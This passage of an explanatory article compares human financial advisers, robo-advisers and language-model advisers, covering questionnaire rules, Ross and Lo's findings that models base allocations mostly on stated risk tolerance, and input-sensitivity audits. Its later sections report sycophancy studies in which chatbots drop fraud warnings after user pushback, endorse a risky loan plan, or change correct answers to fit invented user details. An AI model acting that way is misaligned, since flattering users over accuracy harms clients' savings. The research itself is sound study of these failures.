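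Gemini's recommendations also shifted towards the adviser's own portfolio when the prompt described it, even though the prompt included an instruction to disregard the adviser's background. GPT-4o showed little or no such shift. A firm that replaces an adviser with a model may therefore reintroduce the adviser's bias through the prompt.

### What clients gain from a person

Many people keep paying for advice that trails the market. Foerster and colleagues reported in an earlier paper that even the best-performing advisers did not reliably earn back their fees, but that advisers influenced how much clients saved and how much risk they took. Clients may be paying for this kind of planning, which investment returns don't measure.

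In a 2014 version of their study of Canadian advice, Foerster and colleagues estimated that having an adviser raised the proportion of risky assets by 30 percentage points among households whose access to advice depended on registration rules. They based the estimate on new rules that, around 2001, made it more expensive to operate as an adviser everywhere in Canada except Quebec. Compared with Quebec, households in the rest of the country became about 10% less likely to use an adviser.

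If shares earn 6% a year more than safe assets, holding 30 percentage points more of them adds 1.8% a year (0.30 × 6%) to the expected return. The researchers estimated at the time that advised clients paid 1.7% a year more than they would have paid for a life-cycle fund. Almost all the expected gain therefore went on fees, while the client carried the extra risk. An adviser's encouragement to hold shares may still help someone who would otherwise leave retirement savings in cash for thirty years, but it is harmful for money needed in two years.

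A better test of reassurance comes from a service where the adviser does not choose the investments. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied clients of the fund company Vanguard's hybrid service between January 2014 and March 2018. An algorithm drew up each client's plan and managed the portfolio. A human adviser explained the plan, completed the sign-up, stayed in touch, and could help with matters such as tax and estate planning.

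Greig and colleagues describe a client's decision to stay or leave with a simple model of learning. The client starts with an expectation of how much better the service will do than her alternatives. She then sees how it performs and revises that expectation:

new expectation = w × old expectation + (1 − w) × latest result

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the surer she was at first. In the basic model, she leaves if the new expectation is too low to make up for her discomfort with letting software manage her money.

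Suppose Maria expects the service to beat her alternatives by 4%, and in its first year it trails them by 20%. If the weight she gives her initial expectation, w, is 0.5, her expectation drops to −8% and she leaves. If a good explanation from an adviser had raised w to 0.9, her expectation would drop only to 1.6%, and she might stay. The adviser could also have kept her by raising her initial expectation or making her more comfortable with the software. None of these steps would change the portfolio or its returns.

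Vanguard matched clients with advisers according to workload, so which adviser a client got was close to random. This let the researchers estimate how much advisers matter. They rated each adviser by how many of the adviser's other clients had stayed. In calm markets, clients of advisers with high retention were about 23% less likely to quit than clients of advisers with low retention, and they were also less likely to quit in turbulent markets.

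The calm-market effect was about 21% even among experienced clients, who had seen how the algorithm performed and so had less reason to be pessimistic about it. Greig and colleagues therefore think that advisers help mainly by easing a lasting dislike of dealing with software. In turbulent markets, advisers seem to help by making newer clients less uncertain about returns.

The study compares advisers who are good at keeping clients with advisers who aren't. Because every client had a human adviser, it does not measure how clients would have fared without one. The 2023 paper is also a draft, written before the researchers had fully estimated their model, and Greig worked for Vanguard.

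Persuading clients to stay invested also doesn't protect all of them. Someone who sells a sensible retirement portfolio in a panic may miss the recovery, so an adviser who talks her out of it helps her. But if Maria mistyped her date, an adviser who calms her down without noticing the mistake leaves her house deposit in falling shares, and the firm collects its fee in either case.

### When intuition deserves trust

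Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed some twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as how students would perform or whether prisoners would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the experts or better. One reason is that people, unlike formulas, often reach different conclusions from the same facts.

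Meehl allowed an exception, which psychologists now call the "broken leg" case. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because a broken leg is too rare for the formula to include but has an obvious effect. Similar facts in investing include a client losing their job the week before a large investment, or a brother claiming half the money. An adviser's unease about technology shares doesn't qualify because it is only another forecast.

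The exception is narrower than it sounds, because an adviser who is free to override the software will sometimes think he has found such a case when he hasn't. Suppose an adviser reviews 1,000 automated recommendations, ten of which are badly wrong for a reason the questionnaire missed. He catches six and saves each of those clients $5,000, or $30,000 in all. He also changes 60 sound recommendations because something feels off, which costs those clients an average of $600 each, or $36,000 in all. The clients as a group are $6,000 worse off before they pay him. If he had changed only 20 sound recommendations, they would be $18,000 better off, but that is only $18 per client before his fee.

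These numbers are invented. The studies of advisers don't record how often advisers correct a bad recommendation or how often they spoil a good one.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered a way to judge where an expert's intuition is likely to be good. Kahneman had spent his career on errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regular patterns that a person could learn, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Some of an adviser's tasks come much closer to these conditions than others:

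| Task | Regular patterns? | Prompt, clear feedback? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting a mistyped or contradictory answer | Yes | Yes, the client can confirm it at once |
| Noticing that a client is about to sell in a panic | Fairly regular | Often, because the client sells or stays |
| Noticing that a client no longer understands her decisions | Some signs | Rarely, and sometimes only years later |
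| Judging how much risk a 30-year goal can bear | Some, in long-run averages | No |
| Picking funds that will beat the market | Very weak | No, because luck hides the result |

Fund-picking is particularly hard to learn from experience. Suppose an adviser's favourite funds lag a cheap alternative by 1.5 percentage points a year on average, but the gap in any one year typically differs from that average by 5 points. After n years, chance alone would typically move the average gap by 5 ÷ √n points. By a common rule of thumb, the shortfall can be distinguished from luck once it is twice that size, which takes (2 × 5 ÷ 1.5)², or about 44 years. Having hundreds of clients doesn't shorten this much if they all hold similar funds. This may be why the Canadian advisers kept buying the same kinds of funds for themselves after they retired.

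Advisers quickly find out whether a client is pleased, signs the form or moves the account elsewhere. They can therefore become good at reassuring clients, which fits the differences in retention at Vanguard, without learning whether the plan was right. An adviser who hears back only from contented clients may conclude that his investment judgement is sound.

Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be expert in one part of their job and poor in another, often without knowing where their expertise ends. Auditors may be good with hard figures and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Confidence is not a reliable guide either, because people feel sure when the story in their head is consistent, even if it rests on little evidence. A firm that wants to use advisers' intuition would do better to limit it to particular tasks than to let advisers step in whenever they feel strongly.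 For example, it could let an adviser change a plan after learning a new fact about the client, but not because of a hunch about the market.

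## Finding out enough about the client

A form or a chatbot could ask Maria, just as an adviser could, when she needs her money and whether anyone else owns part of it. To replace this part of the gut check, software has to collect the right facts and give each one proper weight in the recommendation. Regulators have mostly worked on how the facts are collected. Research on language models suggests that software can weigh the facts badly even when it has all the ones it needs.

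### What a questionnaire misses

*Robo-Advisers* (2017), SEC staff guidance that Morgan Lewis reprinted, described client questionnaires that varied widely in length and content. Some firms built a portfolio from the client's age, income and financial goals, while others asked for more. Some forms gave clients no room to add information or explain an answer. The staff also noted that a service's design may not allow employees to ask follow-up questions, resolve contradictions or help clients with the form.

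An honest client can give a misleading answer on a form like this. Maria might tick "10 years or more" when asked how long she plans to invest, because she means to go on investing all her life, although this $40,000 is for a house. The SEC's staff suggested that firms explain their questions with pop-up notes and examples, and a note here could tell her that the question is only about this money. A comment box would help less than it seems to, because software that adds up points for ticked boxes doesn't use comments. The staff warned firms not to imply that they consider extra information from a client if they don't.

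Firms can also ask a question only when an earlier answer makes it relevant. Someone who picks "house" from the menu of goals could see two more questions, about the purchase date and whether anyone else owns part of the money, while someone saving for retirement sees neither. This keeps the form short for most people, so they are less likely to give up or click through without reading.

The guidance only makes suggestions, and firms may meet their duty to give suitable advice in other ways. Four years later, the SEC's examiners still found questionnaires that asked too little. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021) quotes their finding that some firms "relied on just a few data points to formulate investment advice". A summary by the law firm Dechert, *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), adds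 that some firms lacked adequate procedures for asking clients whether their circumstances had changed. Nearly all the firms examined received a deficiency letter, but the letters covered everything from advertising to data protection, so their number doesn't show how many firms had poor questionnaires.

Dechert's lawyers thought the SEC was being somewhat unfair. They argued that regulators tend to treat the main strengths of automated advice, such as its consistency and its ability to serve many people at once, as failures to treat clients individually. That is a reasonable complaint about rules written for human advisers. But treating similar clients alike protects them only if the firm has asked enough to know which clients are similar. If the form doesn't ask when clients will need their money, the firm can't distinguish Maria from someone saving for retirement.

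### Contradictory answers

Suppose Maria mistypes her date as "20 years" but also chooses "house deposit" as her goal. The SEC's staff suggested that when answers conflict, the software could alert the client and invite her to reconsider, or automatically flag the case for the firm to follow up.

An alert costs almost nothing and appears while Maria still has the form open, so it works well for typing errors. It is much less useful to a confused client, because she has to resolve the contradiction by herself. If she is asked which of the two answers is right, she will probably correct the date, but if she is told that her answers prevent the firm from opening an account, she may change whichever one lets her continue. A flag avoids this because an employee sees the case and can ask her what she meant, but the firm has to pay for that employee's time.

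Both methods require someone to decide in advance which answers conflict. A form with 12 questions has 66 pairs of answers (12 × 11 ÷ 2), and one with 30 questions has 435. Most pairs can't conflict, and a careful designer can write rules for those that can. It is harder to catch a wrong answer that agrees with all the others. If Maria types "20 years" and picks "general investing" as her goal, no rule will flag the error.

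The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) expects more than the SEC's staff suggested. Its *Regulatory Guide 255* (2016) sets out three ways a firm can respond when a client gives inconsistent answers. The firm can point out the inconsistency, give her more information and let her change her answers; it can contact her to resolve the inconsistency; or it can exclude her from the automated service.

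The SEC took an interest in whether firms followed its staff's suggestion. In a September 2017 information request to robo-advisers, also in the Morgan Lewis compilation, it asked which answers each firm compared in its reports on inconsistencies, and whether the system automatically told the client about conflicting answers or prompted staff to look into them.

Clients can also create a contradiction after the questionnaire, because many robo-advisers let them choose a different portfolio from the one recommended. The SEC's staff found that some offered no chance to discuss the choice with anyone. The staff suggested that firms explain, perhaps in a pop-up box, why another portfolio might fit the client's goal better. If Maria swaps a cautious portfolio for one with 90% in shares, the box could show her that a 30% fall in share prices would cut her $40,000 to $29,200. She might still make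 the swap, but she would understand the risk.

### Turning clients away

For some people, the right advice is not to invest. According to a summary of FINRA's 2016 report published on JD Supra, a site for law firms' articles, good practice includes assessing whether a person should invest or would do better to save or pay off debt. A robo-adviser that only sells portfolios can do nothing for people who shouldn't invest except turn them away.

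ASIC expects providers to have a "robust" way of filtering out clients whom the service doesn't suit, either before they start or at key points along the way. It is more likely to scrutinise a service that gives every client a recommendation. Outsiders can use the same test, because a firm that never turns anyone away either has unusually similar clients or isn't checking whether the service suits them.

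How well a filter works depends on the questions it includes. In one of ASIC's examples, a client with $7,500 in savings uses a tool that recommends exchange-traded funds. The tool states that its advice doesn't cover repaying debt or building a cash reserve, gives general information about the benefits of both, and asks the client to accept this limit before going on. ASIC considers the resulting advice to be in the client's best interests, provided the tool also checks that the client's circumstances fit the service.

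But suppose this client owes $5,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. Paying it off would save $1,000 a year, while $5,000 in a fund that returns 6% would earn $300. A notice about the limits of the service helps her only if she already suspects that the debt should come first. ASIC's suggested question about mortgages has the same weakness. The client sees a notice that the tool has not considered whether she has a mortgage, followed by a question about whether she would like advice on repaying it. The tool excludes her if she answers yes, but someone who has never thought of repaying early will answer no. A direct question about debts and interest rates would identify both clients, and software could compare the numbers.

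ASIC's example of a hybrid service shows a better use of the filter, in which advisers spend time only on the cases that need them. A client asks for advice on her retirement savings. The tool detects that her situation is more complicated than usual, so it stops and alerts an adviser at the firm. The adviser goes over the information she has already entered with her, looks for gaps and contradictions, and then gives the advice in person.

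A client whom the software turns away can usually start again with different answers. ASIC noticed in another context that people "play around" with the inputs of these tools. Firms could record changed answers and treat a sudden switch from "2 years" to "20 years" as a reason to call the client.

### Whether the facts change the advice

A client can tell a language model anything in her own words, which a form does not allow. But the model can repeat every detail back to her and still base its recommendation on only one of them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call this "heuristic collapse", where a decision that should depend on many facts depends on very few.

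Ross and Lo generated 1,000 fictional clients. Each had an age between 25 and 75, an income, savings, debts, dependants, an investment timeline, a stated risk tolerance and several other characteristics. Among real people these characteristics are correlated. Older clients tend to have more savings, for example, which makes it hard to tell whether age or savings drives a recommendation. Ross and Lo therefore used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the whole range of each characteristic while keeping the characteristics almost uncorrelated.

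They then told four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano) to act as an experienced financial adviser. Each model received a client's profile and a menu of 20 products, ranging from savings accounts and government bonds to index funds and cryptocurrency. It had to choose products, divide the client's money among them and explain how the profile led to that allocation. Every model did this once without tools and once with required web searches for interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions.

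No one can read the reasons for a recommendation directly from the inside of such a model, so Ross and Lo built simpler statistical models to imitate it. For each type of asset, such as shares or cash, this "surrogate" learned to predict from a client's characteristics what percentage the language model would recommend. If the surrogate predicts well, it shows which characteristics the recommendations follow. Ross and Lo gave each characteristic a share of the total importance, so that the shares add up to 1, and combined them into a measure of feature concentration:

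FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

where s₁ is the importance share of the first characteristic and k is the number of characteristics. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Suppose there are five characteristics. If one has a share of 0.80 and the other four have 0.05 each, FC is 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025, or 0.65. If all five count equally, FC is 5 × 0.04, or 0.20. An FC of 1 would mean that a single fact decides everything.

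For GPT-4o's allocations to shares, FC was 0.780. Risk tolerance alone had 88.2% of the importance and contributed about 0.778 (0.882 squared) to FC, so everything else about the client added almost nothing to it. The surrogate accounted for 88% of the variation in these allocations, so it imitated the model well enough for the result to be meaningful.

GPT-5.4 relied less on risk tolerance, which accounted for 55.3% of the total importance. That figure alone puts its FC for shares between about 0.31 and 0.51, depending on how the remaining importance is divided among the other characteristics. Age and investment timeline mattered more in its recommendations than in those of the other models.

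| Model | Importance of risk tolerance for shares, no web search | With web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Web search changed the results only in some cases. Its largest benefit was in GPT-4o's recommendations for cash and savings, where the importance of risk tolerance fell from 82.4% to 42.1%. For shares, Ross and Lo's text gives a 16% rise in GPT-4o's FC, but their table implies a fall of about that size, so the plus sign is probably an error. Users can't count on the benefit, because the models didn't use a search tool when it was merely available, and searched for only 0.7% of clients when the prompt encouraged it.

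Searching also made the recommendations more alike. Ross and Lo measured how much two clients' portfolios overlap on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). If one client has 60% in fund A and 40% in fund B, and another has 40% in A and 60% in fund C, their portfolios overlap by 0.25. On average, GPT-5.4's portfolios overlapped by 0.36 without search and 0.43 with it. Overlap also rose with search for both smaller versions, perhaps because the searches led them to the same few current products.

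High concentration isn't always a fault. For tax-advantaged accounts, whether the client had an education goal accounted for 83.8% of the importance in GPT-4o's recommendations. The menu included a college savings plan, which is of little use to anyone who isn't saving for education, so that fact should dominate. There is also no FC threshold that separates sound rules from unsound ones. For example, a sound rule might score a client's risk tolerance and risk capacity separately and follow whichever is lower. If both scores vary equally across clients, each gets half of the importance and FC is 0.50, which is within the possible range for GPT-5.4.

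The study has other limits. Because the characteristics are unrelated, some of the fictional clients may be people an adviser would rarely meet, such as a 75-year-old who won't need the money for 30 years. The shortest timeline was "1–5 years", so the test can't show whether a model would treat a purchase next year differently from one in five years. The models received each client's complete profile in a single message and couldn't ask questions. All four models came from one company, which has since released newer ones. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 suggests that the newest may do better still. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, though, because GPT-5.4 Mini relied on risk tolerance for shares slightly less than GPT-5.4 did without search.

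### Two clients who both say "aggressive"

Maria and another invented client, Owen, are both 34, have $40,000 each to invest, and describe their attitude to risk as aggressive. Maria's money is her house deposit. Owen also has $60,000 in a savings account and expects to leave his investment alone until he retires. Suppose a model that bases its advice on risk tolerance puts 85% of each client's $40,000 in shares.

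If share prices fall by 30% and everything else holds its value, Maria and Owen each lose $10,200. Owen's savings fall by about a tenth, from $100,000 to $89,800, and he has three decades for them to recover. Maria has $29,800 left but needs $40,000. If she can save $500 a month, she will have to wait about another 20 months to buy her house.

The model took both clients' risk tolerance into account, but not the difference in their capacity. Ross and Lo argue that suitability rules require an adviser to assess both, and FINRA also included both in its account of good practice. How a firm combines them also matters. Suppose Maria scores 9 out of 10 for tolerance and 2 for capacity. Averaging the scores would give her 5.5 and a medium-risk portfolio, which could still lose more of the deposit than she can spare. Using the lower score would give her 2, while Owen, with 9 and 8, would get 8 and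 still have a portfolio with plenty of shares.

### A more favourable view of the same pattern

Fieberg and co-authors also found that recommendations follow risk tolerance, but they were less worried about it. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg's team tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles in the 2025 study *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* and considered the pattern broadly appropriate in light of modern portfolio theory.

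The theory supports them up to a point. In the textbook formula for choosing a portfolio, the only term that differs between clients is λ, the strength of the client's dislike of risk. If the formula describes the whole problem, a good recommendation should depend on nothing else about the client. But the formula covers only one period and one pot of money, and it doesn't account for a house purchase or the chance that the client will lose her job. It therefore omits little that matters for Owen but omits what matters most for Maria.

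Ross and Lo also object that stated risk tolerance is a poor measure of λ. They cite earlier research that found investors overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses, and that people often answer a single question about risk differently when retested. A model that follows the stated answer closely will therefore pass these swings on to the portfolio. Someone who fills in the form after a good year would get more shares just when shares have become more expensive.

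The Canadian advisers tailored portfolios to their clients only weakly, whereas the models err in the opposite direction. Rumpf and co-authors (2026) compared ordinary people, professional advisers and language models directly. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rumpf and co-authors found the models far more sensitive to risk preferences, but that the models also gave noticeably different answers from one attempt to the next. A client who switches from a human adviser to a chatbot may well get a portfolio that is closer to her stated attitude to risk but suits her circumstances no better.

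### What clients think to mention

Real clients rarely provide a complete profile, so important facts come up only if the client thinks to mention them or the chatbot asks.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi et al., 2025) examines language models that interview the client before giving advice. In Ross and Lo's summary, the models drew out clients' preferences as well as people do, but their advice went wrong when they had misunderstood those preferences. So the interview needs its own check, such as a short summary that the client corrects before she sees any recommendation. Maria would probably notice if the summary gave her 20 years.

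Choukhmane and colleagues examined what people write when no one interviews them. They recruited 1,000 US adults and had each write three messages to a language model, one describing their finances and two asking for advice, first on spending and saving and then on investing. After the researchers removed messages that were too vague or appeared to be AI-written, 952 respondents remained.

The researchers then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice all their lives. At each age, they matched a simulated person with a message from a respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaced the financial details in the message with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2 answered in ordinary prose, and a second model turned the answer into amounts to save, spend and invest. The simulation applied realistic investment returns, wages and job losses, then repeated the process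 for the next year.

Most people would have done better by the standards of economic theory if they had followed the model's advice than they did on their own. Nearly everyone would have owned shares, mostly through diversified funds, with the proportion in shares declining after age 45. Almost everyone would have had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. The model also adapted its advice to the concerns people raised, recommending that they save more and hold less in shares when a message mentioned worries about the economy.

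This looks like better tailoring than Ross and Lo found, but the studies are compatible. Allocations can fall with age on average even if age explains only a small part of the differences between clients' allocations. Many everyday messages may also give no clear sign of risk tolerance, leaving the model to rely on other facts.

The advice was weaker on changes of circumstance. After a job loss, it led the simulated people to cut their spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid this. It also relied on rules of thumb and round numbers. Ross and Lo likewise found that when the models didn't search the web, at least 89% of the percentages in each model's portfolios were multiples of five. Rounding does little harm by itself, since the difference between 62% and 60% of Maria's savings is $800, but it suggests that the calculation was not very precise.

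In the simulation, average wealth at 60 was about 5% higher with messages from men, from people who knew more about finance, or from people who had used AI for their finances before. The model recommended holding a smaller proportion in shares in response to messages from women and from people who knew less about finance. It recommended saving less in response to messages from people who had not used AI for their finances.

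To find out why men and women received different advice, Choukhmane and colleagues took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap in diversified shares came from differences in what men and women had written. The remaining third came from the label, because the same message led to advice to hold more shares when it appeared to come from a man. Labels for race had essentially no effect. The results were similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and with GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model.

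Better models may not solve the two-thirds that comes from the messages, because no model can use a fact it doesn't have. Choukhmane and colleagues also tried a more structured prompt, which set out the person's finances in detail, referred to planning over a lifetime and told the model to act in the user's best interest. This made spending steadier and the advice less dependent on rules of thumb, but the model didn't rebalance portfolios more actively. The prompt did roughly the job of a questionnaire, so a firm that offers advice through a chatbot could collect the essential facts on a short form first and leave the conversation for whatever the form missed.

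### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose a compliance officer reads Maria's recommendation from a language model. It puts most of her money in diversified funds, and the stated reasons are her aggressive risk tolerance, steady salary and age. All three are accurate, and the portfolio would be reasonable for many people of 34. The officer would see that the house purchase made no difference only by comparing the recommendation with Owen's. Ross and Lo argue that checking recommendations one by one can't reveal this failure, because it concerns the relation between many clients and their portfolios.

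A good explanation doesn't guarantee that the advice is tailored to the client either. Ross and Lo had two other language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare explanations written with and without web search for 100 clients per model. For GPT-5.4, the judges preferred the version with search 83% of the time for depth and 37% for relevance to the client, with no preference in 60% of the comparisons on relevance. Yet its portfolios became more alike with search. For GPT-4o, the judges mostly found the explanations less relevant with search, although its recommendations depended slightly less on risk tolerance. The two judges agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the results give no reason to treat a well-written explanation as evidence of tailoring.

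The alternative that Ross and Lo propose is to audit input sensitivity, which means checking whether the recommendation changes when the client's facts change. A firm could do this without any surrogate models. It would take one client's profile, alter a single fact, leave the rest alone and compare the results. It should write down beforehand what it expects to happen, since almost any portfolio is easy to justify afterwards. For Maria, the list might look like this:

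| Change to Maria's profile | Expected effect on the proportion in shares |
| --- | --- |
| The money is for retirement in 30 years instead of a house in two | Large rise |
| She expects to lose her job this year | No rise, and more cash |
| She owes $15,000 on a credit card at 20% | Fall, or advice to repay the debt first |
| Her stated risk tolerance drops from "aggressive" to "conservative" | Little change, because the date already limits the risk |
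| The message adds "I am a man" | None |

The last line matters as much as the others. An audit should look for facts that have too little effect on the advice and also for facts that affect it when they shouldn't, as the gender label did in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues.

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single comparison proves little. Suppose repeated answers to the same profile typically differ from their average by 5 percentage points. If the firm runs each version of the profile 20 times, chance alone would typically separate the two averages by 5 × √(2 ÷ 20), or about 1.6 points. A gap of more than about 3 points would then probably be real. The large change that the house purchase should cause would be obvious with far fewer runs. For a robo-adviser with fixed rules, one run of each version is enough.

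The firm would have to repeat the audit with other starting profiles, because some facts matter only in combination. For a cautious client who already holds mostly bonds, a short deadline may rightly change nothing, so an auditor who tested the deadline only on such clients would conclude that the software ignores it. An auditor who tested only the job loss on Maria might see no change in the recommendation because her portfolio was already as safe as possible. It would also make sense to repeat the audit whenever the firm changes the prompt or the supplier updates the model.

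An audit covers only the facts on the auditor's list, so it would miss a case nobody had thought of, such as a client whose brother owns half of her deposit. Firms can find such cases in complaints, in clients' messages to support staff and, at a hybrid service, in the notes advisers make when they change a plan.

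## Stopping a harmful decision before it is carried out

Even when software recommends the right portfolio, the client can still make a harmful decision. She may sell everything in a crash, borrow to bet on a single asset, or send her savings to a fraudster. An adviser who takes her call has a chance to stop her, whereas an app may let her do it in a few taps.

### What an adviser can do

Ruth, an invented client aged 50, has £50,000 invested for her retirement. Share prices drop, her portfolio falls by 30% to £35,000, and she phones her adviser to tell him to sell everything.

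He starts by asking why. Ruth says she can't bear to watch it fall any further, but she still has her job and won't need the money for 15 years. He suggests that they speak again the next day before he places the order, and in the meantime he tries to change her mind. To get back to £50,000, her portfolio has to gain £15,000 on £35,000, or about 43%. After a fall of f, the rise needed to recover is

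f ÷ (1 − f)

so a 50% fall requires a 100% rise. If Ruth's investments return 6% a year from here, she will be back to £50,000 in about six years. In a savings account that pays 3%, it will take about twelve.

This argument is a little weaker than it sounds. Ruth is £15,000 poorer whether she sells or not, and nobody can promise her a recovery. Selling makes the loss permanent only in the sense that she would miss any rebound, unless she bought back in before prices rose. Her decision should depend on whether someone with £35,000 and 15 years to wait should own shares, and a fall in prices doesn't usually change the answer.

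If the client insists, the adviser can refuse to place the order, but the money is hers and she can take it to another firm. If he suspects that someone is pressuring her, he can also alert his firm's compliance staff or one of her relatives.

Tom, another invented client, has the same portfolio, also down to £35,000, and gives the same instruction. He explains that he must pay £30,000 in tax in three months and has no other savings. Another 20% fall would leave him with £28,000, £2,000 short. Tom should sell at least £30,000 now, and an adviser who talked him out of it would harm him. His order is the same as Ruth's, so a system that receives only the orders can't distinguish the two cases.

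### What automation does to clients' mistakes

Robo-advisers prevent some mistakes by leaving clients little to decide, though clients can still withdraw all their money. If the firm picks the funds, a client can't buy a share just because its price is rising. The firm also rebalances by buying shares after a fall, when many people would rather sell.

Evidence that software improves investors' habits comes from a large Indian brokerage with more than 800,000 retail accounts. In July 2015 it introduced a tool that read a client's holdings, calculated a better mix by Markowitz's method and offered to make the trades with one click. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, measured three bad habits among its users:

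- the disposition effect, which is selling shares that have gained while holding on to those that have lost
- trend chasing, which is buying whatever has just risen
- the rank effect, which is selling the holdings with the most extreme returns.

All three habits declined after clients adopted the tool, among both sophisticated investors and beginners. People who adopt such a tool may already be trying to invest better, so the researchers also compared clients who answered a phone call with clients who missed one, since answering a call is closer to chance than choosing to adopt the tool. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi also report in their working paper that the habits weakened but did not disappear.

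Other effects depended on how clients had invested before. Clients who held few shares increased the number they held by more than 80% and cut their portfolio's volatility by more than half. Clients who were already well diversified traded more and paid higher fees, but their returns did not improve. The one-click button apparently made it easy for them to trade too often.

None of the three habits is panic selling, and the disposition effect is close to its opposite. A client who overcomes it becomes more willing to sell investments that have fallen in value, which is sensible for a failing company's shares but won't help Ruth. Clients also spent more time on the phone with the brokerage's human advisers after they adopted the tool, so the software may not explain all of the improvement.

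The crash of early 2020 was a more direct test. *Judge me on my losers* (Liu, Yang and Wen, 2023) studied how using robo-advisers affected investment performance during it. The Minnesota Star Tribune article *When markets turn down, why robots beat humans at picking stocks* (2024), which appears to describe the same research, reports that robo-advisers can help newer investors calm their panic. But performance is an indirect measure of panic, because a client can lose less in a crash by holding a safer portfolio, without ever having been tempted to sell.

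Most of the large robo-advisers emailed clients to keep them calm during the coronavirus sell-off, according to an analyst quoted in InvestmentNews' *How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off*. The article also reports very few rebalancing trades after a week of sharp falls, and a suggestion that managers might be waiting for markets to settle. If so, people at these firms were delaying the share purchases that the rebalancing rule would normally make after a fall.

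Clients seem to have been satisfied. *Robos Slightly Topped Human Advisors in Client Satisfaction During Crisis* (ThinkAdvisor, 2020) reports a survey in which 55% of robo-advisers' clients said the crisis had significantly increased their confidence, compared with 28% of human advisers' clients, even though the human advisers had kept in touch more diligently. But share prices had recovered by the time the article appeared, so clients who had done nothing had reason to be pleased. The survey doesn't show how many had sold.

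### Chatbots that agree too easily

Someone who asks a chatbot about a bad plan may hear that it is a good one. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who plans to take out a $50,000 personal loan and invest it in cryptocurrency. The chatbot objects. The user replies that he has done his research, has an exit plan and only wants help finding a good interest rate. The chatbot then agrees that he has thought it through and suggests where to compare loans. A better answer would have respected his right to decide but repeated that the interest rate matters much less than the plan. It would have offered to help with the loan after they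 had examined the plan. The example does not show how common this failure is.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, measured how often something similar happens when the investment is a fraud. He gave seven models descriptions of twelve investments. Three were sound, three were risky but lawful, and six were fraudulent or too good to be true, such as a fund that promised 40% a year with no volatility. The user asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations and was already enthusiastic in the other half. The user then pushed back twice against any warning, for example by claiming to have researched the investment or saying that others had bought it.

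Models did not soften their warnings when the user was enthusiastic, although Powdthavee had expected them to. On a scale from 0 (no warning) to 5 (an unambiguous fraud warning), warnings about the six worst investments averaged 4.64 with an enthusiastic user and 4.57 with a neutral one. Models switched from withholding their endorsement to giving it in only 9 of 3,350 later answers.

The pushback weakened some models' warnings. GPT-4o mini's average fell by 2.33 points after the first objection, from a clear fraud warning to moderate caution. In one conversation it dropped the warning and gave the user a checklist for going ahead. GPT-4o's warnings fell by about half a point, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly stronger. A client's protection therefore depended on which chatbot she used. All seven models now have successors, so the rankings are out of date.

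For comparison, 1,201 American adults read the same descriptions and played the part of a knowledgeable adviser. The table shows how often each group endorsed the investment in its first answer.

| Type of investment | People | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound, such as an index fund | 78.3% | 44.1% |
| Risky but lawful, such as a high-yield bond fund | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent or too good to be true | 13–14% | 0% |

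People also dropped their warnings more often. Depending on the type of fraud, between 16% and 26% reported doing so after the first pushback, while the chatbots did so in 0% to 8% of their answers. The gap was smaller when GPT-4o's scores of what people had written were used instead of their own reports, and more than a quarter of people wrote nothing usable at that point. The participants were members of the public in an online survey, whereas a licensed adviser has training and could lose their job over a fraud, so the result is better evidence about asking a friend than about asking a professional.

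This caution has a drawback for the sound investments in the top row. The chatbots hardly ever warned against an index fund, but they declined to endorse it more than half the time. A nervous beginner who needs encouragement to move her retirement savings out of cash may not get it.

The test also leaves out cases like Ruth's, because every scenario was about whether to put money into something. Most bad plans are not frauds. The $50,000 crypto loan is lawful, and the models disagreed much more about lawful but risky investments than about frauds, with Claude's warnings averaging 3.60 and Gemini's 1.93.

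A chatbot may also change its answer to fit what it has stored about the client, even if she does not argue with it. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions with known answers about company accounts. In some versions the user disputed the model's answer, and in others the researchers added invented details about the user's beliefs and past behaviour that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 answered 87% of one set correctly and did no worse when the user proposed a wrong answer, but its score fell to 49% with the invented details. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 89% to 69% when the user proposed a wrong answer, and to 55% with the invented details.

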